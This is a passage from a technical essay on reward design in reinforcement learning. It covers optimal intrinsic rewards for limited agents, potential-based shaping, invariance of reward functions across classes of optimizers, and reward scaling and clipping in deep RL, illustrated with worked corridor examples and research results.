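A smaller example shows why a limited agent can need a reward that the designer doesn't care about. The corridor now has one more cell, so the goal lies to the right of cell 4. Reaching the goal earns 1, and γ = 0.9. The agent knows how the corridor works but can only compare two-step plans, and it picks at random when they tie. From cells 3 and 4, a two-step plan can reach the goal, so the agent heads straight there. In cells 1 and 2, every plan is worth 0, so the agent wanders. From cell 1 it takes 8 steps on average to reach the goal, when 4 would be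 enough.

With an added reward of 0.5 for entering cell 3, going right from cell 1 is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and going left is worth 0. In cell 2, going right is worth 0.5 and going left is worth 0. In cell 3, walking to the goal is worth 0.9, while stepping back and returning is worth 0.45. In cell 4, finishing is worth 1 and turning back is worth 0.5. The agent therefore finishes in 4 steps, the fewest possible.

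Suppose the designer then upgrades to a planner that looks three steps ahead. In cell 4, stepping back into cell 3, returning, and then finishing is worth 0.5 + 0.9² × 1 = 1.31, while finishing at once is worth 1, so the planner steps back. In cell 3, its best plan is to go through cell 4 to the goal, so it steps forward. In cell 4 it makes the same calculation and steps back again, so it never finishes. Without the extra reward, this planner would have taken 5 steps on average.

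Under the ranking view, the function with the extra 0.5 was wrong all along, because looping has a higher return than finishing (2.37 against 1.18 from cell 1). It still worked very well as an instruction to the two-step planner. An extra reward of 0.1 would have worked for both planners, but the designer could not have told 0.1 from 0.5 by testing only the two-step planner.

### Limited and unlimited agents

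Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) generalized this in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. They argued that because agents are limited, designers should often give them rewards that differ from the designers' own, and that the right difference depends on the limitation. In one experiment, a simulated bird searches for worms at the ends of three dead-end corridors. The designer measures success by the number of worms eaten. The alternative reward functions add a bonus for actions the agent has not taken recently in its current state, so that an agent too far from a worm to plan a route will at least search systematically.

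The researchers varied the planning depth from 0 to 9 steps. At depth 0 the agent acted at random, so the reward function made no difference. At depth 8 or more it could plan a route to the worm from anywhere, and no reward function did better than the designer's own. The bonus helped at the depths in between, and a planner with the bonus sometimes did as well as one without it that planned two steps further ahead.

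The benefit can be much larger when the limitation is in what the agent perceives. In a second version, the bird can see a worm only when it is in the same cell, and its model of the world wrongly assumes that what the bird currently sees is all it needs to know. Singh and colleagues report that over 10,000 steps, an agent with the designer's own reward ate about 1 worm, because its model kept predicting food where it had found food before, so it got stuck. An agent that moved at random ate about 61. With the best reward function, which gave the bonus for untried actions a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of only 0.147, the agent ate 409.

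The matching claim, that an unlimited agent gains nothing from a reward other than the designer's, was a conjecture in 2010. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) argues that an unlimited agent trained on the designer's own reward already gets the highest expected score any agent could, so no other reward function can improve on it. This is nearly true by definition. "Unlimited" is also a very demanding condition, because the score covers the agent's whole lifetime, including its mistakes while learning. A Q-learner that will eventually find the best policy is still limited, as is practically every agent outside small test environments.

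Another experiment with a simulated bird suggests that a reward fitted to a learner can carry over between environments. The agent's model could not represent a dark room in one environment and a strong fan in another. The best reward functions penalized the agent for being in places where its model predicted badly, so it took the long way around. In the fan environment, the agent scored 0.034 per step with the designer's own reward, 0.081 with the reward function tuned for that environment, and 0.078 with the one tuned for the dark room. Sorg and colleagues call this a small, preliminary illustration. The ranking view would lead one to look for the reverse, a reward function that stays fixed, along with its environment, while the learner changes.

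### A reward that reverses the designer's preferences

The added rewards in the corridor and the worm hunts left the designer's goal in place, but an experiment by Sorg goes further. A Q-learning agent can eat worms in one corner of a grid or carry a worm to another corner to catch a fish. The designer values a worm at 0.04 and a fish at 1. The agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish because it has to carry the worm all the way without eating it.

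Sorg searched for the best reward function for lifetimes between 1,000 and 50,000 steps. With 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the agent has time to learn to fish but too little left to benefit from it. The best reward functions in this range gave high reward for eating worms and heavily penalized eating fish. From 26,000 steps on, they gave high reward for eating fish and penalized eating worms. With the designer's own values plus the best constant added to every reward, the agent did not switch to fishing until lifetimes reached about 40,000 steps. The switching point also depended on the learner's settings. An agent that took more random actions was more likely to eat its bait on the way, so the best reward function favored worms up to longer lifetimes.

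At 20,000 steps, the best reward function ranks the policies in nearly the wrong order by the designer's standards. It is best because this learner does better in that time if it doesn't try to fish.

### The same attitude in practice

Designers were adjusting rewards to suit their learners long before anyone stated the optimal reward problem. Dyna-Q, which Sutton introduced in 1990, learns a model of its environment and uses it to practice between real steps. If the environment changes, the model goes out of date, and an agent that relies on it may never detect the change. The Dyna-Q+ variant therefore adds an exploration bonus. If the agent has not tried an action in a given state for τ steps, the planner treats that action as if it earned r + κ√τ instead of r, where κ is a small constant. Sorg cites this bonus as an early case of a reward designed to compensate for a limitation, the model's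 assumption that the environment never changes.

The usual test is a maze whose shortest path closes after 1,000 steps, when a longer one opens. Dyna-Q+ collects more reward than Dyna-Q both before and after the change. *Worksheet 9* (2019), a university exercise sheet, asks students to explain the earlier advantage, which probably arises because the exploration bonus also helps the agent find the first path sooner. The bonus depends on the agent's own history, so it isn't a function of position in the maze, and nobody would include it in a description of the task.

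Sowerby and colleagues take a more cautious approach, in which the designer starts from a target policy π⁺ and accepts only reward functions that make it the best policy. This still leaves a lot of choice. In a small grid with a goal and a lava cell, they generated about 10 million random reward functions, and 5,000 of them had the target policy as their best one. Q-learning learned at very different speeds from these 5,000. To find a good one directly, they use a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently:

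maximize δ, subject to, for every state s and every action a other than π⁺(s):

Q(s, π⁺(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + δ at the real discount factor γ

Q(s, π⁺(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + δ at a smaller discount factor γ̃

−1 ≤ every reward ≤ 1

The Q-values assume the agent follows π⁺ after the action in question, which makes them linear in the rewards. δ is the "action gap", the margin by which the right action's Q-value exceeds those of the others, and a wider gap makes errors in the learner's estimates less harmful. The second constraint requires the right action to have the highest value even if the distant future counts for less, so that the learner can find it without looking as far ahead. Without the limits on the rewards, the program could widen the gap indefinitely by scaling up all the rewards.

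For the grid with lava, the usual rewards are −0.04 per step, 1 for the goal and −1 for the lava. The program produced −0.0223, 0.6119 and −1. Over 100,000 steps, Q-learning ranked the target action highest 88,364 times with these values and 83,666 times with the usual ones. In the corridor of 60 states, adding a constant extra reward at every third state slowed learning compared with adding none, while a sequence of extra rewards that rose towards the goal sped it up. Sowerby and colleagues tested only Q-learning, apart from preliminary results with one other algorithm.

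More recent frameworks put the learner in explicitly. The general procedure that Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, sets out takes as inputs the environment with its original reward function R̄, a target policy π^T, a set of allowed reward functions, a criterion I and a learning algorithm L. In round k, a "teacher" chooses

Rₖ = argmax over allowed R of I(R | R̄, π^T, πₖ₋₁)

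where πₖ₋₁ is the learner's current policy and I measures how much the reward would help it learn. The learner then updates its policy with L and Rₖ, and the next round begins. One version of the method computes the rewards once, without looking at the learner's policy. In the adaptive version, learners with different starting policies get different reward functions for the same task, and each learner's reward function changes as it improves.

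### The objection that this confuses the task with a teaching aid

A defender of the ranking view can accept all these results but object to how they are described. The optimal reward problem contains two functions. The designer's measure F ranks behavior without reference to any learner and represents what the designer wants. The other function, r*, is a teaching aid and, like a series of practice tasks or a well-chosen starting table of Q-values, does not define the task. On this account, the instruction view still relies on a ranking and has only moved it from the reward function to F.

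Confusing the two can also do harm, as with the bicycle that rode in circles. This is why Devidze says a designed reward should, among other things, preserve the best policies, as potential-based shaping does. Sowerby and colleagues impose a similar condition with their target policy.

Defenders of this view reply that the designer deploys only the trained agent, so the agent's users have no reason to care whether the reward function stated the task faithfully. (Whether the trained agent pursues reward as a goal, which the AI researcher Alex Turner denies, is a separate matter.) Insisting on a faithful reward can also make the agent perform much worse, as the difference between 1 worm and 409 shows. Singh and colleagues make this point against potential-based shaping in particular, arguing that a guarantee about the best policies is of limited use to an agent that cannot reach them.

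Searching for a good reward function also takes computation, and testing 3,240 candidates takes many agent lifetimes. Bratman and colleagues therefore set a stricter test, in which an agent that uses part of its computing time to search for a better reward must beat an agent that uses the same total time only to plan with the designer's reward. They report that their design passes in several simple environments and in the board game Othello.

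The objection seems right about meaning and the reply seems right about engineering, but the reply depends on having F as well as r*. Singh and colleagues could count meals, so they could tell that a reward for not being thirsty was working. In many projects, only the training reward is written down. An engineer who found the reward function that Sorg computed for 20,000 steps, with no record of the learner or its lifetime, would reasonably conclude that the designer wanted the agent to avoid fish. If the engineer then gave the agent 50,000 steps to learn in, the reward function would still penalize fishing, even though fishing would now be the better choice.

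## The view that meaning is fixed relative to a class of optimizers

A label such as "for Q-learning, 20,000 steps" would have protected the engineer who found Sorg's reward function, but it would not help anyone using a different learner. On the middle position, the label should be more general, naming a class of optimizers and stating which features of the reward function matter to that class. The other features, perhaps including the scale of the numbers, then reflect only how the designer happened to write the function down.

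Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out the mathematics for this position in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), while studying reward learning, in which an algorithm infers a reward function from data such as expert demonstrations or people's comparisons between two runs. Many reward functions usually fit the data equally well, and the researchers wanted to know when it matters which one the algorithm returns. A designer who passes a reward function to a colleague with a different optimizer faces the same question.

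### When two reward functions count as the same

Let f be anything that someone can compute from a reward function in a given environment, such as the correct Q-values, the set of best policies, or the policy that an idealized optimizer returns. Two reward functions are equivalent for f if

f(R₁) = f(R₂)

This rule sorts all possible reward functions into groups, which together form the "invariance partition" of f. In the corridor, the reward of 1 at the goal and the penalty of −1 per step lead to the same best policy but different Q-values, so they belong to the same group if f is the set of best policies and to different groups if f is the table of Q-values. An engineer may rewrite a reward function in any way that keeps it in its group, just as the C standard lets a compiler rewrite a program in any way that preserves its observable behavior.

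Some partitions are finer than others. Skalse and colleagues write f ≤ g if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), for all R₁ and R₂

so that every group of f lies inside a single group of g. This condition settles exactly when a reward function obtained through f is safe to use for g. With unlimited data from f, a learning algorithm can find out which group of f contains the true reward function, but it may return any member of that group. If f ≤ g, every member gives the same output for g as the true function, so the choice does no harm. If the condition fails, some group of f contains two reward functions with different outputs for g, and no amount of data from f can show which of them is right.

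It follows that f ≤ g whenever the output of f is enough to compute g. For example, Q-values determine the optimal policies, so a reward function that gives the right Q-values also gives the right optimal policies. Sometimes neither f ≤ g nor g ≤ f holds, and then the two sources together narrow down the reward function further than either does alone.

One surprising consequence of the order, which Skalse and colleagues point out, is that noisy comparisons are more informative than perfect ones. Suppose a safe action earns 1 for certain, and a risky one earns 3 or 0 with equal chances. Someone who compares the three outcomes without mistakes reveals only that 3 beats 1 and 1 beats 0. The same answers fit a reward function with 1.5 in place of 3, under which the risky action averages 0.75 and is no longer the better choice. If the person makes random mistakes, more often when two outcomes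 are close in value, the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart the values are. Skalse and colleagues warn that this result depends heavily on the noise following one particular formula.

### What different solution concepts ignore

Besides potential-based shaping and multiplication by a positive number, the results involve a third kind of change, called S′-redistribution, which alters the rewards for different next states but keeps their average for each state and action. If an action leads to A or B with equal probability, rewards of 2 for A and 0 for B can become 1 for each. No policy's expected return changes, because the agent controls the action, not the outcome.

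They also consider two solution concepts in which the agent does not always take the best action. A Boltzmann-rational policy chooses each action with probability

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/λ)

where the sum runs over all actions a′, the Q-values assume that the agent acts as well as possible afterwards, and λ is a "temperature". A high temperature makes the choice nearly random, and a low one makes it nearly always the best action. This type of formula is known as a softmax. A maximum-entropy policy uses the same formula with different Q-values. It maximizes the return plus a bonus for randomness, so its Q-values also count the bonus that it expects to collect later.

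The table shows which changes leave each output the same. "Can change" means that at least some changes of that type alter it.

| Output | Potential-based shaping | Redistribution over next states | Multiplication by a positive number | Other changes that keep the best actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set of best policies | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Boltzmann-rational policy | Same | Same | Can change | Can change |
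| Maximum-entropy policy | Same | Same | Can change | Can change |
| Preferences over lotteries of runs | Same if all starting states have equal potential | Can change | Same | Can change |

The first row allows many changes to the reward function. A designer can pick any number Ψ(s) for each state and choose new rewards R₂ so that the average of R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) equals Ψ(s) for the actions that were already best and is lower for all the others. Every reward function with the same best policies has this form. The ranking of the other policies can change almost completely.

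Shaping does not change the two softmax policies because it subtracts the same amount, Φ(s), from every Q-value in state s, and the softmax formula depends only on differences between Q-values. The last row concerns a person who chooses between gambles over whole runs. This person can compare a run that ends in A with one that ends in B, so redistribution affects their preferences. The run ending in A is better under rewards of 2 and 0, but the two runs tie under rewards of 1 and 1. The person may also compare runs from different starting states, so those states need the same potential.

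### Multiplying every reward by ten

Suppose an agent chooses once between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0. An optimizer that returns the best policy always picks the first. A Boltzmann-rational agent with λ = 1 picks it with probability

e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 2.718 / 3.718 ≈ 73%

If the designer multiplies both rewards by 10, the exact optimizer's choice stays the same, but the softmax agent now picks the first action with probability e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + 1), or 99.995%. Raising the temperature λ to 10 brings this back to 73%. So the scale of the rewards has no meaning for the class of exact maximizers, but for softmax agents with a fixed temperature it determines how random the agent's choices should be.

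A difference in scale can be hard to see. With γ = 0.9, the step penalty in the corridor equals the goal reward multiplied by nine, plus a shaping term whose potential is 10 in every cell except the goal, where it is 0. The two reward functions therefore rank all policies in the same order. But in cell 3, "right" beats "left" by 0.19 under the goal reward and by 1.71 under the step penalty, so a Boltzmann-rational agent with λ = 1 goes right 55% of the time under the goal reward and 85% under the step penalty.

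For a maximum-entropy agent, the scale of the reward can even reverse which action it prefers. Suppose the action with reward 1 ends the run, and the action with reward 0 leads to a state with ten further actions, each of which earns nothing and ends the run. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the discounted entropy bonus for choosing at random among the ten actions is 0.9 × ln 10, or about 2.07. The agent therefore picks the action with reward 0 about 75% of the time. Multiplying the rewards by 10 leaves the bonus at 2.07 but raises the other action's reward to 10, so the agent almost always picks the other action.

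The Boltzmann-rational agent prefers the action worth 1 at either scale, even though its row in the table matches the maximum-entropy agent's. I think this is an important limit on the use of invariance partitions in a theory of meaning. They identify which reward functions are synonyms for an optimizer, but two optimizers can have all the same synonyms and still produce different policies. A class of optimizers therefore needs a common solution concept as well as a common partition.

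Two versions of one algorithm can belong to different classes of optimizer. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) describes a maximum-entropy algorithm that was particularly sensitive to the scale of the rewards. When rewards were small, the policy became nearly uniform and performed much worse. The best scale differed between environments and was the only setting the researchers found they had to tune. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), modern versions usually adjust the temperature automatically so that the policy's randomness matches a target. If every reward is ten times larger, the temperature can rise tenfold too, and the policy that solves the problem stays the same. A label that gave only the algorithm's name would therefore not show whether the scale of the rewards matters.

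Training for language models often has a similar structure. The objective is a reward for each response minus a penalty, with weight λ, for moving away from a reference policy, which is usually the starting model. For a prompt x and response y, the best policy is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt leaves this policy unchanged. It also leaves unchanged the probability that a person prefers one response to another, under the standard model of such choices. Comparison data cannot reveal the added amount, but this use does not need it, so here the refinement condition holds.

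The scale of the rewards also matters for this class. Suppose there are two possible responses, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0, and the reference policy produces the first 10% of the time. With λ = 1, the best policy produces the first response 23% of the time. If the rewards are ten times larger, it does so more than 99.9% of the time. A label for this class would have to include λ and the reference policy.

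### A reward learned in one environment and used in another

The discussion so far assumes a fixed environment. Redistributing reward over next states is harmless only under the transition probabilities the designer used to compute the averages, and Skalse and colleagues show how badly it can fail under different ones.

Suppose that in a simulator, the action "forward" takes a robot to A with probability 0.9 and to B with probability 0.1, and that the true reward is 1 in both cases. A reward of 7 for A and −53 for B also averages 1, so the simulator's Q-values, and any policies computed from them, are the same for both reward functions. On the real robot, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The true reward still averages 1, but the other averages −5.

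Any other number would work in place of −5. The two rewards have to satisfy one linear equation for the simulator and one for the robot, and two such equations in two unknowns have a solution whenever the two pairs of probabilities differ. The general theorem uses the same argument. For any true reward function, any two sets of transition probabilities, and any table with one number for each state and action, there is a reward function that is equivalent to the true one under the first set of probabilities and whose average rewards under the second set match the table wherever the probabilities differ.

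The problem remains when the gap between the environments is smaller, but it requires more extreme rewards. If the robot's probabilities were 0.89 and 0.11, the two rewards would have to be 61 and −539 to average −5. A designer who knows that the true rewards lie in a narrow range therefore has some protection, which the theorem does not account for.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example in which the agent does the opposite of what the designer wants. On a slippery grid, the action "right" moves the agent right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability 1/3. The average reward for "right" is 1 if each of these moves earns 1, and also if the straight move earns −1 and each diagonal move earns 2. On a grid that isn't slippery, "right" always produces the straight move, so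 the first reward function favors it and the second penalizes it.

All this requires rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, it must be the same for A and B, so an average of 1 means both rewards are 1. Skalse and colleagues note that redistribution is then impossible. But the true reward may in fact depend on the next state. A designer can often move the information about outcomes into extra states, but someone learning the reward function from data may have no observations of those states.

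The assumption also doesn't help when the discount factor changes. Suppose an agent can go from s₀ to s₂ directly or through s₁. Skalse and Abate consider raising the reward for the step into s₁ and lowering it for the step out. If the changes are +90 and −100, they cancel exactly at γ = 0.9, because this is potential-based shaping. At γ = 0.85 they add 90 − 85 = 5 to the value of the detour, and scaling up both changes would add more. Two reward functions that are equivalent at one discount factor can therefore have different best policies at another, however close the two factors are.

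A wider class of environments leaves fewer safe changes. As Ng and colleagues showed, potential-based shaping is the only addition that is always safe. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, proved that this remains true even if the designer knows that certain moves are impossible. (The proof assumes that wherever two next states are possible, the agent might have separate actions for reaching them.)

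Data from several environments can make up for some of this. In the robot example, if the designer also knew that the reward averages 1 when the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, both rewards would have to be 1. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a learned reward as transferable to a set of environments if the policy that is best for it is nearly optimal for the true reward in all of them. This seems to me the right form for a claim about meaning, since it states the environments to which the reward function applies. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) developed a method for choosing the environment in which the expert should demonstrate next. They prove a guarantee on how much data the method needs, with a rate that does not depend on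 the number of available environments. In their experiments, the method also significantly reduced the number of demonstrations needed.

### Separating the reward from the planner

The results above assume that the optimizer's solution concept is known. If it is unknown, behavior alone reveals almost nothing about the reward. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) defines a planner as any rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy. Given a policy π, the task is to find a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

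Any reward function will do, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always returns π. A less artificial alternative comes from reversing two signs. Let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as planner p would treat its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

An agent that always goes right in the corridor may be maximizing a reward of 1 at the goal or minimizing a reward of −1 there. Observing the agent in more environments would not separate these explanations, since they predict the same behavior in all of them.

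Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably identify the correct one. The negated pair is about as simple as the original, since a program needs very little extra code to reverse two signs. Other wrong explanations are probably simpler than the right one, such as one in which the agent cares only about the next reward and receives 1 for whatever it does. A realistic account of a human would have to include details of human biases, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their case for these wrong explanations being simpler is mostly qualitative. They conclude that inferring people's preferences requires assumptions about what counts as reasonable behavior, which observation cannot supply.

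The result shows that even the sign of a reward function has meaning only relative to a class of optimizers. Many optimization programs minimize a cost, and a file of costs looks the same as a file of rewards. This is less of a problem for reward functions that people write by hand, because an engineer normally knows whether a program maximizes or minimizes.

Partial knowledge of the planner can be enough to infer a useful reward. Skalse and Abate study what happens if we wrongly assume that an agent is Boltzmann-rational when inferring its reward function. If only the temperature is wrong, the inferred function still ranks all policies correctly. If the agent follows another rule that gives every action a positive probability and the best actions the highest, the inferred function still has the correct optimal policies but may misrank the others. The maximum-entropy agent that preferred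 the action worth 0 falls outside this class, and the method can get even the optimal policy wrong for agents like that.

### Optimizers that miss the optimum

By the standard in the first row of the table, a reward function is good enough if it has the right best policies. Skalse and colleagues caution that people often use algorithms that are not guaranteed to find a best policy, so it may be prudent to preserve the entire order of policies.

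Suppose three actions are worth 1, 0.9 and 0 under the true reward function, and 1, 0 and 0.9 under a substitute. The first action is best under both. A learner that never discovers it will settle on the second action if trained on the true function, but on the third if trained on the substitute, and the third has a true reward of 0. Skalse and Abate prove that such pairs exist in every environment with more than one state or more than two actions.

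*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) first showed that two reward functions rank all policies alike if and only if potential-based shaping, redistribution over next states and multiplication by a positive number can turn one into the other. In the refinement order, the ranking therefore lies between the Boltzmann-rational policy and the set of optimal policies. A reward function inferred from a Boltzmann-rational expert is thus safe for an optimizer that needs the whole ranking, whereas one inferred from an optimal expert may not be.

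Even the full ranking of policies may not be enough for a learner that starts from scratch. The step penalty and the goal reward rank every policy the same way, but Q-learning explores the corridor much better with the step penalty.

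## Do guarantees about the best policy hold for a learner with limited time?

A result about potential-based shaping explains why Q-learning explores the corridor so much better under the step penalty. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two learners that use Q-learning with a table. The first receives the ordinary reward plus the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ(s) is the potential of state s. The second receives only the ordinary reward, but each entry in its table starts at Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) instead of Q₀(s, a).

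Suppose both learners have the same experiences. For a step from s to s′, the first learner corrects its entry in proportion to

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and the second in proportion to

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, so it can move outside the maximum, which makes the two expressions identical. Both tables change by the same amount, so the gap between them stays at Φ(s), and the same argument applies to the next step.

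Within any one state, the second table is higher by the same amount for every action. The two learners will therefore choose each action with the same probability throughout training, provided their rule for choosing depends only on the differences between Q-values. Such rules include taking the action with the largest value, doing so with occasional random actions (ε-greedy), and softmax.

In the corridor with γ = 0.9, the step penalty equals nine times the goal reward plus shaping with a potential of 10 in every cell. So a Q-learner that starts at zero under the step penalty behaves exactly like one that earns 9 at the goal and starts at 10. Dividing the rewards and Q-values by nine doesn't change its choices, so it also behaves like one that earns 1 at the goal and starts at about 1.11. Correct Q-values in that corridor are at most 1, so every action turns out worse than its initial estimate,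 which makes the agent explore systematically.

Adding a term to the reward can therefore change the learning time from exponential, as with the goal reward, to polynomial, as with the step penalty, or the reverse, even when the term provably preserves the best policy. So Wiewiora warns designers to choose potentials with care.

Since the starting point is part of the optimizer, potential-based shaping in effect adjusts the optimizer through the reward function. Wiewiora suggests that designers who store values in a table set the starting values directly instead. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that the two methods are also equivalent when the learner uses a neural network.

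### A perfect hint and four starting values

In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) tested how much the starting values matter when the shaping is as good as possible. Their agent had to cross a 25 × 25 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, with a reward only at the goal. Each cell's potential was its correct value under the best policy. With this potential, the best actions earn exactly 0 and all others earn less, so the agent could in principle recognize a good action after one try.

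When all the Q-values started at −1 or at 1, the learner did not converge within 100,000 steps. When they started at 0, it converged quickly but took many more steps to become stable. Starting at 0.01 solved that problem. (Müller and Kudenko explain that this value is slightly pessimistic about the best actions, which would fit −0.01 better.)

They also derive a condition for useful shaping. When the agent first tries an action, all the entries still have their starting value Q₀, so the entry moves towards R′ + γQ₀, where R′ is the reward including shaping. It rises if

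R′ > (1 − γ)Q₀

and falls if R′ is below that threshold. For shaping to guide the agent, the entry should rise after a step to a state with higher potential and fall after a step to one with lower potential.

The failures follow from this. With γ = 0.95, the value in the later grid experiments, Q₀ = −1 gives a threshold of −0.05. In the starting corner, 48 steps from the goal, walking into a wall earns about −0.0045, which is above the threshold, so the entry rises and the agent walks into the wall again. With Q₀ = 1, the threshold is 0.05, and even the best action loses value when the agent tries it. With Q₀ = 0, the best action stays level with the untried ones.

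### Adding the same constant to every reward

Designers who use neural networks cannot easily choose the starting Q-values, but they can shift the rewards. Müller and Kudenko note that adding a constant c to every reward is equivalent to shaping with a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state, because γΦ − Φ = (γ − 1)Φ = c. A negative c therefore works like raising the starting Q-values, and a positive c works like lowering them.

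Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) put this to use in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*. In a maze with a reward of 1 at the goal, Q-learning with a negative shift learned faster than with a standard bonus for rarely visited states. A positive shift helped in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data and cannot try anything new, so it helps if actions missing from the data look bad. *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) describes using a constant shift to repair exploration in a deep Q-network (a neural network that learns Q-values) that was learning to tune another algorithm.

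Sun and colleagues state that adding a constant c to the reward does not change the best policy. In their formula, this adds c/(1 − γ) to every Q-value, which is correct if runs never end. Müller and Kudenko point out that the result can fail when runs end, because the potential at the end of a run has to be zero.

For example, suppose cell 1 of the corridor also has a trapdoor that ends the run with no reward. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 at the goal, the returns from cell 1 are:

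| Constant added to every reward | Walk to the goal | Take the trapdoor | Wander forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.81** | 0 | 0 |
| +0.2 | 1.35 | 0.2 | **2** |
| −1 | −1.9 | **−1** | −10 |

Adding +0.2 to each step makes staying in the corridor earn more than finishing, while adding −1 makes the wrong exit best because it is the quickest. The step penalty was safe in the original corridor only because the goal was the sole exit. To keep the ranking, the designer would have to add c/(1 − γ) to the final step instead of c. In the last row, that means adding −10 instead of −1, which lowers all three returns by 10.

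Even when Müller and Kudenko kept the potential at zero at the end of an episode, the size of the shift in potential strongly affected deep Q-networks. In Mountain Car, a standard task where a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, only two of the several shifts they tried, including no shift at all, led to policies that solved the task reliably. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, every shift in the wrong direction left performance close to zero. Bahrpeyma concludes that designers should tune the offset of a potential.

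### When the time limit ends a run

Training software usually stops a run after a fixed number of steps, which causes trouble however the designer treats the last state. If that state keeps its potential, the leftover term γᴴΦ(s_H), where H is the step limit, biases the return, as *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) notes. With a limit of 200 steps, this term is 13% of the final potential at a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and less than 0.01% at γ = 0.95.

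If the software sets the last potential to zero instead, the agent can receive a large reward in whatever cell it is in at the end. Müller and Kudenko saw this in a version of their grid with a reward of −1 per step. To compensate for the penalty, they lowered all the potentials by about 20, so ending far from the goal earned a large positive shaping reward. In some runs the agent learned very quickly, but in others it got stuck moving in and out of a cell where the time limit had ended an earlier run.

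Some researchers deliberately give up the guarantee. If a task gives a reward only at the goal and the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, all episodes that miss the goal have the same return, however close they came. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) therefore leaves the final potentials nonzero, which may change the best policy but has a stronger effect on learning speed.

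This trade can also happen by accident. An earlier method turned arbitrary advice, such as a bonus for moving right or down in a grid, into a potential that changed during training. It sped up learning, and its inventors claimed that it preserved the best policy. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, showed that this claim was false. Their correction preserved the best policy, but good advice then no longer sped up learning. Their own alternative uses the advice to bias the agent's choice of actions instead of changing the reward, and reduces the bias to zero over time.

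### Scaling and clipping the rewards

Multiplying every reward by a positive number never changes the ranking of policies, and it makes no difference to a Q-learner whose table starts at zero, but neural networks are more sensitive. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) explain that when the values a network has to learn are twice as large, its errors and last-layer weights both tend to double. The updates to the earlier layers depend on the product of the two, so they become four times as large.

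Scores differ enormously between Atari games, which was a problem for DQN, the deep Q-network that learned to play dozens of them in 2015 with the same settings. Its designers clipped the rewards, so that anything above 1 counted as 1 and anything below −1 counted as −1. Clipping, unlike scaling, can change the best policy. In Ms. Pac-Man, ten pellets are worth 250 points and a single ghost can be worth 1,600, but after clipping the pellets are worth 10 and the ghost is worth 1.

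Van Hasselt and colleagues wanted to train on the unclipped scores. Their method, Pop-Art, rescales the network's learning targets to a standard size and adjusts the last layer so that the network's predictions stay the same. This changes the optimizer but not the reward function. With raw scores, typical update sizes across 57 games spanned more than six orders of magnitude. Clipping reduced this to almost four, and Pop-Art to less than two.

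In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent with Pop-Art learned to hunt ghosts, while the clipped agent did not favor them over pellets. But training on the real scores did not always lead to better play. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly and advance to the next level, but the clipped agent shot at anything that moved and scored more points in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the discount factor, which made both agents ignore anything more than about a dozen seconds ahead. The clipped rewards misstated the score but led to a higher one, as the instruction view would allow.

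The effect of clipping also depends on the optimizer. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) reports results for single agents that each learned all 57 games. The standard agent's median score barely reached 60% of human performance with clipped rewards and was close to 0% with unclipped rewards. With Pop-Art, the median was 110% with clipped rewards and 101% with unclipped rewards. An engineer who tested only the standard agent might conclude that the unclipped score was a bad reward function.

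According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), later agents mostly compressed large values with a squashing function instead. This can change the target again when outcomes are random. For example, an equal chance of 300 or 0 points averages 150, which is more than a certain 100. If the function were a square root, the gamble would average about 8.7 after compression, which is less than the 10 for the certain reward.

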